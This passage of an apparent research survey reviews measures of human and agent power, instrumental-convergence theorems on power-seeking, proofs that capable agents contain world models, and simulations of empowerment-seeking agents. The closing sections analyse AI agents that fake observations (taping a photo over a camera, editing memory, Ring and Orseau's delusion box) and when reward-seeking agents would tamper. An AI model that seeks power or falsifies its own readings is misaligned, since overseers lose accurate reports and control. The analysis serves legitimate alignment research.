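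The lamp with two unmarked buttons shows how knowledge raises a person's score. With ζ = 2 and the goals "on" and "off", a person who knows the wiring scores log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit. A person who must guess reaches each goal half the time and scores log₂ (1/4 + 1/4), or −1 bit. An AI system that maximizes W therefore has a reason to label the lamp's buttons.

The agent also has a reason to offer the person fewer options. Heitzig and Potham model people as e^β times as likely to choose the right action as any given wrong one. If each option fulfills a different goal, the best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, and W is 2.4 bits. With 100 options, the person picks the right one only 17% of the time, and W falls to 1.5 bits. A count of reachable outcomes would rise from 4.2 bits with 19 options to 6.6 bits with 100.

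The measure also bears on Ofer's objection. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of world states rather than a single one, partly because single-state goals would cause problems when someone refines the world model. If a modeler adds the unread blog to the state, the goal "the lamp is on" covers more states but is still one goal, and W doesn't change. Someone must still make an arbitrary choice about which sets of states are goals, but it is easier to argue about which differences a person might care about than about how many states there are.

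### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect this kind of measure to empowerment. They use a version of W that Heitzig and Potham developed further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Between the two they place *goal revelation*, the number of bits that someone watching the path of world states would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. For goals that no single path can fulfill together, each equally likely beforehand, they prove that

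floor set by W ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to path ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here is measured over the whole path, and the person can react along the way. The first inequality holds because when people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually infer the goal from the outcome. If a person with two possible goals succeeds nine times in ten, an observer can guess the goal from the outcome and be wrong at most one time in ten, so the observer learns at least 0.53 bits about the goal. The second holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and the third because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting.

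None of the inequalities holds in reverse. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and a robot can offer either of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person reach any one goal at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 paths, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer the switches, even though the person can't reach any goal with them.

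In the dark room with the dial, a sensor hid a difference that a goal might depend on, but here the state includes differences that no goal depends on. Leaving the switches out of the readings would reduce the board's score to 0, but the designer would have to know already that they were useless.

Goal revelation also has a flaw, since it can stay high even when a person never achieves their goal. If someone rewires an interface so that pursuing either of two goals produces the other, an observer who knows about the rewiring learns as much about the person's goal from the outcome as before. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the rewiring, while the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

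They also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a goal and nobody had rewired anything. Even in these environments, empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state only 58% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did so only 42% of the time. All of this assumes that the person, the robot and the observer see the full world state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that partial observability would change both the calculation of what people can attain and the argument about what an observer can infer.

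### What such theorems can predict

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting rearranged reward functions. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there and staying. If agents would do so, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, the number of states is a poor predictor of their behavior.

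Turner's reply about encodings only partly answers this objection. It can establish that an agent distinguishes the states of Dreamland, but the agent could still value those states equally. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that rearranged versions of those values matter only if training could easily have produced them. For example, he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and the opposite preference was not equally likely.

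Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. But Tarsney proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of options. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other four equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, and an agent that likes only one does better with the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

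Tarsney expects power to be a better predictor for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For nearly every goal, that ability is at least as good as any alternative, if the agent doesn't have to give up too much to get it. This still depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, because Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if the outcomes are fine-grained enough.

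## Proofs about the world model behind successful behaviour

An agent can choose well by planning over belief states, but that doesn't prove it has to represent the hidden world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. If he was right, a successful agent might rate its successors using only sensor readings. Several recent proofs assume that an agent succeeds and derive what it must know.

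### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes goals as instructions and sees the world state at every step. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent with different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

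√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method infers a probability from how the agent bets. Suppose a worn switch makes a lamp flash with probability 0.7 each time the agent presses it. The agent commits to a bet by raising an arm before it presses the switch ten times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds with at most six flashes, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds with more than six. More than six flashes has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. If the dividing line is seven instead, at most seven flashes has a probability of 0.62, so the agent raises its left arm. It changes arms when the line moves from six to seven only if the flash probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

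An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the agent could bet wrongly at six and at seven, but not at five or eight, since at six and seven the worse bet still succeeds more than half as often as the better one. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. The formula allows the same error, 0.065, for a perfect agent with up to 101 sub-goals and for an agent with δ = 0.9 and up to 1,001 sub-goals.

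*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* describes simpler bets that need fewer presses. The agent chooses between betting on one press without a flash (a miss) and betting on several flashes in a row. A perfect agent prefers three flashes in a row (probability 0.34) to one miss (0.30), but prefers one miss to four flashes in a row (0.24). These two choices place the flash probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

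Richens and colleagues' proof assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that doesn't act at random. The building with two doors doesn't meet these conditions because its doors lock. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within the failure rate on every goal, but the proof relies on this only for a small set of either-or goals like the bets above. The method also worked on less reliable agents. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

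However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve with its next move, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and an action can be the best whether it works 70% of the time or 7%. Even a perfect agent with long goals can be ignorant of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, goals of up to 101 sub-goals allow an error of more than 0.004.

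### Goals about states the agent cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds with hidden states. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet always gets at least half the best possible success rate without its bets revealing anything about the world.

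An agent can use random choice in place of memory when states look alike. In the paper's three-state example, two states give the same sensor reading but need different actions. A memoryless agent that picks its action at random at every step eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

The proof uses the same idea. After betting on the number of flashes, the agent only has to find the switch and press it ten times. There is no deadline, so wandering at random works as well as any planned route, and the agent never needs to know where it is. The only decision that matters is the bet, and the right bet depends on the true flash probability. An agent that bets well must therefore encode that probability in its behavior, even if its sensor gives the same reading in every state.

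This is possible only because the goals are about real states. An outsider who sees the world state can tell whether the agent succeeded, but the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Suppose the worn switch moves a hidden dial instead of flashing a lamp. An agent that bets well on the dial must encode the right probability, but it could not have learned that probability from its own readings. The probability would have to come from a designer or from a training process that scores the agent by the dial's true position.

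The theorem doesn't hold if the goals are about sensor readings. When every state gives the same reading, the best behavior doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so they can't be recovered from it. It is still unknown which probabilities can be recovered in less extreme cases. The theorem might also fail if there is a penalty for taking too long, because wandering at random would then no longer be the best plan.

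### Bets on future readings

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers the case where success depends on readings. Different hidden worlds can produce the same readings, so the agent's choices can't in general reveal the hidden transition probabilities. Nayebi instead asks what the agent must be able to predict.

The framework for this is the *predictive state representation*, which Michael Littman and others introduced in 2001. A *test* is a sequence of actions together with a condition on the readings that follow, such as "open the left door and see the prize". Given the agent's history, each test has a probability of success. The agent's *predictive state* is the list of these probabilities for a chosen set of tests. It describes the agent's situation without referring to hidden states. A belief state determines all these probabilities, but two different beliefs can give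 the same list. For example, two beliefs that differ only about a dial that never affects a reading give every test the same probability.

In Nayebi's tasks, the agent bets on whether a test will succeed, and the test's actions are then carried out regardless of the bet. The agent's *regret* is the share of the best possible success rate that it misses. A test is clear-cut if its probability of success is at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. If the agent's average regret is 2%, wrong bets on clear-cut tests make up at most 3% of all its bets.

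A second theorem is about memory. Suppose an agent reaches the two doors after passing a sign that is correct 85% of the time. If it has forgotten what the sign said, it must bet on the left door with the same probability whatever the sign said. If it always bets on the left door, it wins 85% of the time when the sign said "left" and 15% when the sign said "right". Its average regret is then 0.41, and mixing its bets doesn't lower it. Any agent with a lower average regret on this pair of histories must remember something about the sign.

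Yes-or-no bets can't recover the whole predictive state, since an agent bets the same way on a test with a 60% chance of success as on one with a 90% chance. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with known odds. The odds at which it switches to the lottery reveal the test's probability of success. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

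Nayebi's conclusion is less surprising than that of Richens and colleagues, because the tasks are themselves predictions. But it requires weaker assumptions, because the agent can act at random and only needs to do well on average. The tests must include enough cases where "yes" is clearly the right bet and enough where "no" is, or an agent could do well by always betting "yes".

What the agent has to represent also depends on which tests it faces. An agent could bet perfectly on every test in the dark room without representing the dial. But if each dial position triggers a different sound one step later, the agent has to keep track of the dial to bet perfectly on tests about the sound.

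### How little an agent needs

*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* looks for the simplest world consistent with everything the agent could observe. Two world states are equivalent for the agent if, for every sequence of actions, both lead to the same probabilities for all present and future readings.

The paper's example has five states and an agent that can only watch a display:

- **State 1** shows 0 or 1 with equal chance and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal chance.
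- **State 2** always shows 0 and leads to state 4.
- **State 3** always shows 1 and leads to state 4.
- **States 4 and 5** show 0 or 1 with equal chance and never change.

From states 1, 4 and 5, the agent sees what looks like a fair coin toss at every step. An outsider knows that only state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, but the agent can treat 1, 4 and 5 as a single state that never changes. This simpler model predicts its readings perfectly.

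Such a model always exists if the sensor and the world's dynamics are continuous and the set of world states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Every finite world meets these conditions. In the grid where the agent can push the box but not see it, the simplest model is a grid with no box. Every plan has the same chance of producing each sequence of readings in this model as in the real world, so an agent whose goal depends only on readings can plan equally well in either. An agent with a goal about the box can't use this model because it leaves the box out.

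An agent with a single task may need even less. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot's memory as an *information transition system*, a set of internal states with a rule for updating them after each action and sensor reading. The system is *sufficient* if the current internal state, the action and the new reading always determine the next internal state. A sufficient system is *minimal* if merging any of its states would make it insufficient or lose a distinction the task requires. For any set of required distinctions, the minimal sufficient system is unique apart from the names of its states.

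In one example, a robot has to keep going around a ring-shaped room in the same direction. Red and green gates divide the ring into regions, and each region has one gate of each color. The robot senses the color of each gate it crosses and can choose which color to cross next, so it keeps its direction by alternating colors. It needs only three internal states: no gate yet, last gate red and last gate green. It doesn't need to know which region it is in, how many regions there are, or whether it is going clockwise.

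Sakcak and colleagues also describe a task that allows no such reduction, in which a robot must work out its position in an L-shaped corridor of unknown dimensions. The robot has to track the exact set of position and corridor combinations that are still possible, because merging any two such sets would lose information it needs.

The robot in the ring doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the robot has one task and their agent has many. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for a single task reveals about a fully observed world. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the transition probabilities and then learns which policy is best for one reward function. With N states and M actions, there are Mᴺ deterministic policies that depend only on the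 current state. Swapping the effects of actions shows that each policy is equally likely to be the best, so the observer learns exactly N log₂ M bits about the transition probabilities.

For a world with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing that world fully takes 1,900 separate transition probabilities, so perfect behaviour on one task can leave most of them undetermined. The calculation assumes that the observer's initial uncertainty treats all actions alike and that the reward isn't the same in every state.

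### From a world model to a choice of successor

Suppose the two doors no longer lock, so the agent can get from any state to any other. Being able to leave adds one option to each room, so the rooms' order doesn't change on either count. If an agent does well on many goals about the world state, including the dial, it must have a model of how the dial behaves.

Even so, it goes left only if its goal depends on the dial. If it seeks the room with more distinguishable readings one step ahead, it still goes right, because its model correctly predicts that turning the dial won't change the reading.

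An agent therefore needs a model of the hidden world to rate successors by their hidden parts, but it can have the model without rating them that way. If it plans in the simplest model consistent with its readings, it can't compare dial positions, because that model has no dial. With a full model, it can rate successors by either world states or readings. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves a model is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding out which rating an agent uses would require offering it successors that the two ratings rank differently, as in these two rooms.

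## Simulated agents that choose successors by their options

Simulations can follow an agent over many successive choices, which hand counts and proofs rarely do. Most simulations that compare option-seeking agents vary the agent's goal rather than its sensor, but the oldest kept the goal fixed and varied the sensor.

### Evolving a sensor

In 2005, and again in 2008, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a sensor for an agent on an endless grid. A source at the center gives off a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. The sensor has up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent, none more than 10 cells away in any direction, and it reports only which detector picks up the strongest signal. The agent can stay put or step to a neighboring cell. Evolution added and removed detectors and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment after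 subtracting a small penalty for each detector. In the 2008 version, they repeated this for starting cells from 0 to 20 steps east of the source.

In four steps the agent can reach 41 cells, but 20 detectors allow only 20 readings, so every layout gives some cells the same reading. Evolution determines which ones. For starting cells up to 11 steps from the source, the best detectors formed a compact cluster, whose readings show roughly where the agent is relative to the source. From 12 steps on, they formed an arc, whose readings show only the direction of the source. The change probably occurs because the source moves out of the detectors' range at about that distance. Arcs had already appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but they scored lower than clusters there.

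Repeated runs produced almost the same sensor each time far from the source, but different clusters with equal scores close to it. Klyubin and colleagues also fixed the sensor and evolved the agent's set of possible jumps instead. Many very different sets did equally well. They argue that an agent chooses its actions freely and can make up for an odd set of jumps, while a sensor is limited to whatever signal the world provides. They expect the energy costs and mechanical limits of real bodies to narrow the choice of actions.

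In the experiment, the best sensor for counting options depended on where the agent lived. Success was measured only by empowerment, so the experiment doesn't show that such a sensor helps an agent survive.

### Two sources of food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared three kinds of agent in one small world to see what option-seeking agents do over a lifetime. Kiefer (2025) had noted in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that earlier experiments comparing the three let the agents see the whole state, so nothing was hidden from them.

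The new world is a 5 by 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners, eight steps apart. The agent always knows its position and its energy, which starts at its maximum of 30 and falls by 1 per step. Visiting a source that has food adds 15. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only when standing on it. Anywhere else, its reading for that source is random, with equal chances of showing full or empty.

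The agents plan over their position, their energy and a belief about each source. Those beliefs fade quickly. If an agent leaves a full source and walks to the other one, the chance that the first is still full has dropped to 51% by the time it arrives, barely above the 50% for a source it has never visited.

**The maximum occupancy agent** tries to keep its future behavior as varied as possible. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent maximizes the entropy of its future actions and, if the designer wishes, of its future states as well. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the states a weight of zero, so only actions count. The value of position and energy s with belief b is then

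V(s, b) = ln Σ exp[γ × expected V after action a], summing over actions a

The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. An agent that always had five actions available would have a value of about 161. A dead agent has only one action and a value of 0. The agent therefore looks for food, even though it has no explicit goal of finding food or surviving.

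**The active inference agent** has preferences about which states to be in and also tries to avoid uninformative readings. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions with a low *expected free energy*:

G = risk + ambiguity + γ × expected G afterward

Risk measures how far the states the agent predicts differ from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable its readings would be even if it knew the hidden state. Here the agent has no preference among living states but strongly prefers any of them to having no energy. It often departs from the best action under G when a setting d is low, but almost always takes it when d is high.

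Ambiguity and risk both draw this agent to the food. Away from the sources, each of its two food readings is a fair coin toss, so ambiguity is 2 bits per step, compared with 1 bit on a source, where only one reading is random. With equal preferences, risk is lower where the next state is harder to predict, which is also on a source because the agent's energy may or may not jump there.

**The empowerment agent** maximizes its five-step empowerment, with a reading that consists of its position, its energy and the two food readings.

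The maximum occupancy agent traveled widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. As d rose from 0.5 to 10, the active inference agent's average life grew from 539 steps to 4,883, but the spread of its movements shrank from the equivalent of 15 evenly visited cells to 2.

A fair comparison requires two agents that act about equally randomly. At d = 0.8, the two agents had similar policy entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over its actions, and similar lifespans.

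| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 | Active inference, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | almost none |
| Time spent on a source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Time spent two or more steps from a source | 42% | 22% | at most 0.2% |

The maximum occupancy agent made more trips than the other agent did at any value of d that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried. The two agents differ in where their random choices lead, since an agent can choose just as randomly and still drift back to the same corner.

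Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a penalty of 100 for the active inference agent's death, although the agent's stated preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382. At the higher penalty, the agent became very cautious and covered much less of the grid. The lower penalty made it explore more, so that choice can't have produced the gap. They also tested a second world in which a visit can use up the food, but the probabilities they list for it are identical to those of the first, so either the list contains an error or the second world isn't a separate test.

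The result is little help in deciding whether an agent should rate readings or world states, because the maximum occupancy agent rates neither. It counts its own actions, regardless of their effects. It would have no preference between the two doors from the start of the report, since each room allows four actions. Its sensor matters only because better knowledge of the food helps it stay alive and keep acting. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also did not run the same agents with the food visible, so the effect of hiding it is unknown.

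### Why the empowerment agent stayed at one source

The empowerment agent went to one source and explored only the cells nearby. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe its behavior as qualitatively similar to active inference and attribute it to the agent's horizon. The horizon was five steps and the sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one source cannot take the other into account, however good its sensor is. The experiment therefore can't show that agents that value visible control settle where their readings are good.

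The other two agents had an effective horizon of about 100 steps and planned to use the readings they would get along the way, while the empowerment agent rated fixed sequences of five actions. So the empowerment agent differed from the other two in at least its goal, its horizon and its use of feedback.

Its sensor probably mattered too, the energy reading more than the food readings. From a corner, a well-fed agent can reach 19 of the 25 cells in five steps, which is 4.25 bits. From the center it can reach all 25, or 4.64 bits. If it counted only positions, it would leave the corner. It must stay mainly because, near a source, it can influence its later energy by choosing how many steps to spend on the food, and it can read the result. An empowerment agent with the same body and food but no energy gauge should drift toward the middle until it is within five steps of starving.

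A longer horizon would be the obvious test, but it would take a lot of computation, because ten steps give almost 10 million action sequences to check for each combination of position, energy and beliefs. Two other tests would take less: moving the sources closer together, or lowering γ to 0.8 for the other agents, which would cut their effective horizon to about five steps. If those agents then also stayed at one source, the horizon would be the likely cause.

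### Control over the wrong thing

Csaky used much smaller worlds to isolate one failure at a time. Each world has a hidden 4-bit target with 16 equally likely values, and the agent succeeds if it can name the right value at the end. The worlds are small enough to calculate every outcome exactly. Every agent finds the best plan for its own goal, so any failure results from the goal rather than from a poor search.

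| World | What the agent maximizes | What it does | Success | Bits left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variable | Empowerment | Sets a variable unrelated to the target | 6.2% | 4 |
| Delayed sensor | Information gained in the next step | Fails to open the sensor | 6.2% | 4 |
| Inspect or overwrite | Accuracy of its final prediction | Overwrites what it has to predict | 6.2% | 4 |
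| Finer target | Reward during training | Learns only the part that training rewarded | 25% | 2 |

In the first world, the agent can either inspect the target or set an unrelated 8-bit variable. Setting the variable gives 8 bits of empowerment, so the agent does that and must then guess the target, with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. A better sensor would not help because the agent already sees the variable perfectly. It would therefore make the same mistake whether it rated successors by world states or by sensor readings.

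In the second world, one of two first actions opens a sensor and the other doesn't. Neither reveals anything immediately, so an agent that looks for information only one step ahead rates both at 0 bits, even though opening the sensor would let it read all 4 bits on the next step. The 6.2% success rate is for an agent that breaks this tie by leaving the sensor closed. If it tossed a coin instead, it would open the sensor half the time and succeed in about 53% of runs. The result in the third world also depends on how a tie is broken, since an agent can predict its target perfectly either by inspecting it or by setting it to a fixed value.

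Csaky's alternative is an agent called Bridge-Gap Pursuit. It keeps a running total, Φ, of what still stands between it and the target:

- its remaining uncertainty about the target
- its lack of access to conditions under which a sensor would be informative
- its lack of control over the parts of the world that matter for the task
- the part of that control whose results it cannot see
- a penalty for control over things that don't matter

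At each step the agent's reward is the drop in Φ. These drops add up to the difference between Φ at the start and Φ at the end, so the agent gains nothing by making progress and then undoing it. A variable counts as relevant only if changing it would bring better evidence about the target later or change the task reward. In the delayed-sensor world, opening the sensor lowers Φ before the agent has learned anything. The agent succeeded every time in all four worlds and left no bits unresolved.

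That perfect score is less impressive because the designer gave this agent its target, while the empowerment agent had no information that the 8-bit variable was irrelevant. Csaky acknowledges that the designer must choose the target and that an active inference agent with a long horizon and the right model could do as well in some of these worlds. The benchmarks are best read as showing which goals fail even with perfect planning. They don't show how often such traps occur in less contrived worlds.

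### A cue in a maze

Planning one step ahead is enough for an agent to seek information if the information arrives immediately. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) put an active inference agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is trapped there and keeps getting the same reading. It plans only one step ahead, but it visits the cue first because the cue immediately gives it 1 bit of information.

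Wilson and colleagues calculated this agent's empowerment to see whether gaining information had increased it, though the agent itself doesn't seek empowerment. In their version of the maze, the possible readings are "cheese", "shock", "left" and "right", and the last two come from the cue.

At the start, the left and right arms are each equally likely to give cheese or a shock. The agent therefore has only two distinguishable actions, entering an arm and visiting the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. In an arm, its empowerment is 0 bits. After seeing the cue, it has three actions with different, predictable results (cheese, a shock or the cue again), so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This matches the proofs about context, in which knowing more about the present state raises the average score.

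But the rise depends on how one defines a reading. In a widely used software version of the same maze, the reading also includes the agent's position, which makes 24 possible readings. Going left and going right then give different readings whatever the agent finds there, so its empowerment is at the maximum from the start. Visiting the cue no longer increases empowerment, although the agent learns exactly as much from it as before.

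The agent should choose the same successor in both versions if the arms are still traps, because an arm then scores 0 in each. The versions differ in whether the score reflects the value of the cue. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of reading that the agent has preferences about, in this case cheese and shock. The measure would then depend on the agent's goal, although its appeal was that it didn't need one.

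### What each agent in a group tries to control

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives each agent in a group its own sensor matrix, which selects the parts of its future state that count toward its empowerment score. Each agent treats what the others do as noise. The method approximates how small pushes affect the group's motion, so it can calculate empowerment for more than a hundred agents at once.

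The simplest group is two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent turns one pendulum and is scored only on that pendulum's angle. If one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the other down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get upright. When the right-hand agent maximized its partner's empowerment instead of its own, the partner got upright in many cases where it would have been too weak to do so alone.

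The larger group is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to align with their neighbors. When they followed only that tendency, they soon all headed the same way, and each agent's influence over its own heading declined. When each agent maximized its empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner found nearly the opposite in 2019. Their agents tried to keep as many different future views of their neighbors available as possible, and they formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction. The newer study cites this contrast as a sign that the choice of sensor matters. That may well be right, but the studies also differ in how the agents move, what actions they can take and how they calculate their options. In the newer study, the sensor selected the angle for both the pendulums and the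 flock. Running the flock again with a sensor for position, or for the view of neighbors, would have tested the idea directly.

### Counting paths without a sensor

Some option-seeking systems have no sensor in their formula at all. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a physical system toward states from which its future could unfold in many ways. For a present state x, they define the entropy of all the paths the system might take over a time τ:

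S(x, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x), over all paths

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. The force points in the direction in which S rises fastest. It may act on only one part of the system, such as a cart, but S depends on the paths of every part.

The simulations covered four systems. A particle in a box moved to the center. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright. In a simulation modeled on an animal tool-use test, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pushed down on two handles at the same time, which pulled an object within reach. Interesting behavior appeared only if the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and τ was long enough, for instance longer than the pole takes to swing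 through half a circle.

Unlike empowerment, this measure counts changes that none of the agent's sensors would register and variety that the agent doesn't control. Random noise, for example, adds to the entropy of paths but not to empowerment. If the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, the force vanishes, but empowerment can still be high.

The pole allows a rough comparison, because Klyubin and colleagues balanced one in 2008 with an empowerment agent. The agent could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. It rated each successor by how much its next ten pushes could affect the pole's angle, the only reading that counted. It kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. A few leaning states scored up to 0.07 bits higher than the upright one, but the agent could not reach them.

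A rating by one sensor reading and a rating by the paths of the whole system both favored an upright pole. This agreement may be partly due to a lucky choice of reading. In the 2008 simulation, a fallen pole stays down, so the agent scores 0 because the angle can't change, even though it can still push the cart back and forth. If the agent's sensor also reported the cart's position, it would still have options after the pole fell.

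The two ratings should differ in the tool-use test. A disc that counted only its own possible positions would have little reason to free the disc in the tube, just as the agent that couldn't see the box had no reason to approach it. But the force in the simulation depends on the paths of all three discs, including the one in the tube. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling futures from a learned model of its world. Such an agent would take the disc in the tube into account only if its model included that disc.

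### Questions that toy worlds leave open

In nearly all of these simulations, the researchers calculated the ratings from a correct model of the world. The simulations therefore don't show how much more a poor sensor would matter to an agent that had to learn its model from its own readings.

Death is also simpler in a toy world, where the maximum occupancy agent avoids it because it is a state with no variety. Kiefer objects that when a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, which leads to a state of higher entropy. An agent that wanted as much variety as possible should then find death attractive. Counting only the agent's actions avoids this result, but Kiefer thinks it does so by assuming that there is an agent, separate from its environment, whose actions are worth preserving.

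None of these studies compared the behavior of two agents that differed only in their sensors. The two-source grid would suit such a comparison. One could give the empowerment agent a horizon long enough to cover both sources, then run it with and without its energy gauge, and with the food visible either from everywhere or only at the source. For agents with learned models, Csaky proposes removing one term of Φ at a time. Without the term for unseen results, for example, the agent should start to confuse control it can verify with control it can't.

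## Thought experiments about goals defined on observations

An agent that wants certain readings can get them by changing the world or its sensor's output. The simulated agents could not tamper with their sensors while they acted, so they had to change the world. Thought experiments are a way to work out what an ideal planner would do without that limit.

### One world model, four kinds of goal

A goal can depend on the state of the environment, on the agent's sensor readings, on its internal state (such as its memory) or on its actions. Suppose a lamp is broken and the agent can try a repair that works nine times in ten. The agent could instead tape a photo of a lit lamp over its camera. It could also write "lamp on" directly into its memory, which otherwise stores what the camera records.

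| Action | Chance that the lamp is on | Chance of the reading "lamp on" | Chance that the memory holds "lamp on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the lamp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape up the photo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the memory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with an environment-based goal repairs the lamp. One with an observation-based goal tapes up the photo, and one with a goal about its memory is indifferent between the photo and the edit. An agent that only wants to press the repair button presses it whether or not the repair works.

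These agents all have the same correct world model. The agent that tapes up the photo knows that the lamp is still broken, so a better model would not change what it does. A worse model might, because an agent that hasn't thought of the photo repairs the lamp under either of the first two goals. Until it thinks of the photo, we therefore can't tell from its good behavior which of the two goals it has.

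Refusing the photo isn't conclusive either, because an observation-based goal could heavily penalize the sight of a hand taping a photo to the camera. Such a goal is more contrived than "lamp on", so an environment-based goal is the simpler explanation, but confirming it would require examining the agent's internal workings.

### The delusion box

In 2011, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, generalized the photo into a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that is a program for the box. The box runs the program on the reading from the world and passes the result to the agent. At the start, it passes every reading on unchanged.

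The agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's idealized learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, so it serves as a theoretical limit. Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have explored enough to assign the box's existence a probability P high enough for the argument to hold.

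**The reward-seeking agent** finds a reward between 0 and 1 in each reading, and it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, even if the agent gets nothing when the box turns out not to exist. If the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

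P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5, this is two thirds. The agent only has to overwrite the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world.

**The goal-seeking agent** succeeds if its readings meet some condition once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose three faked readings would meet the condition, while the real work takes ten steps. The agent uses the box when P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

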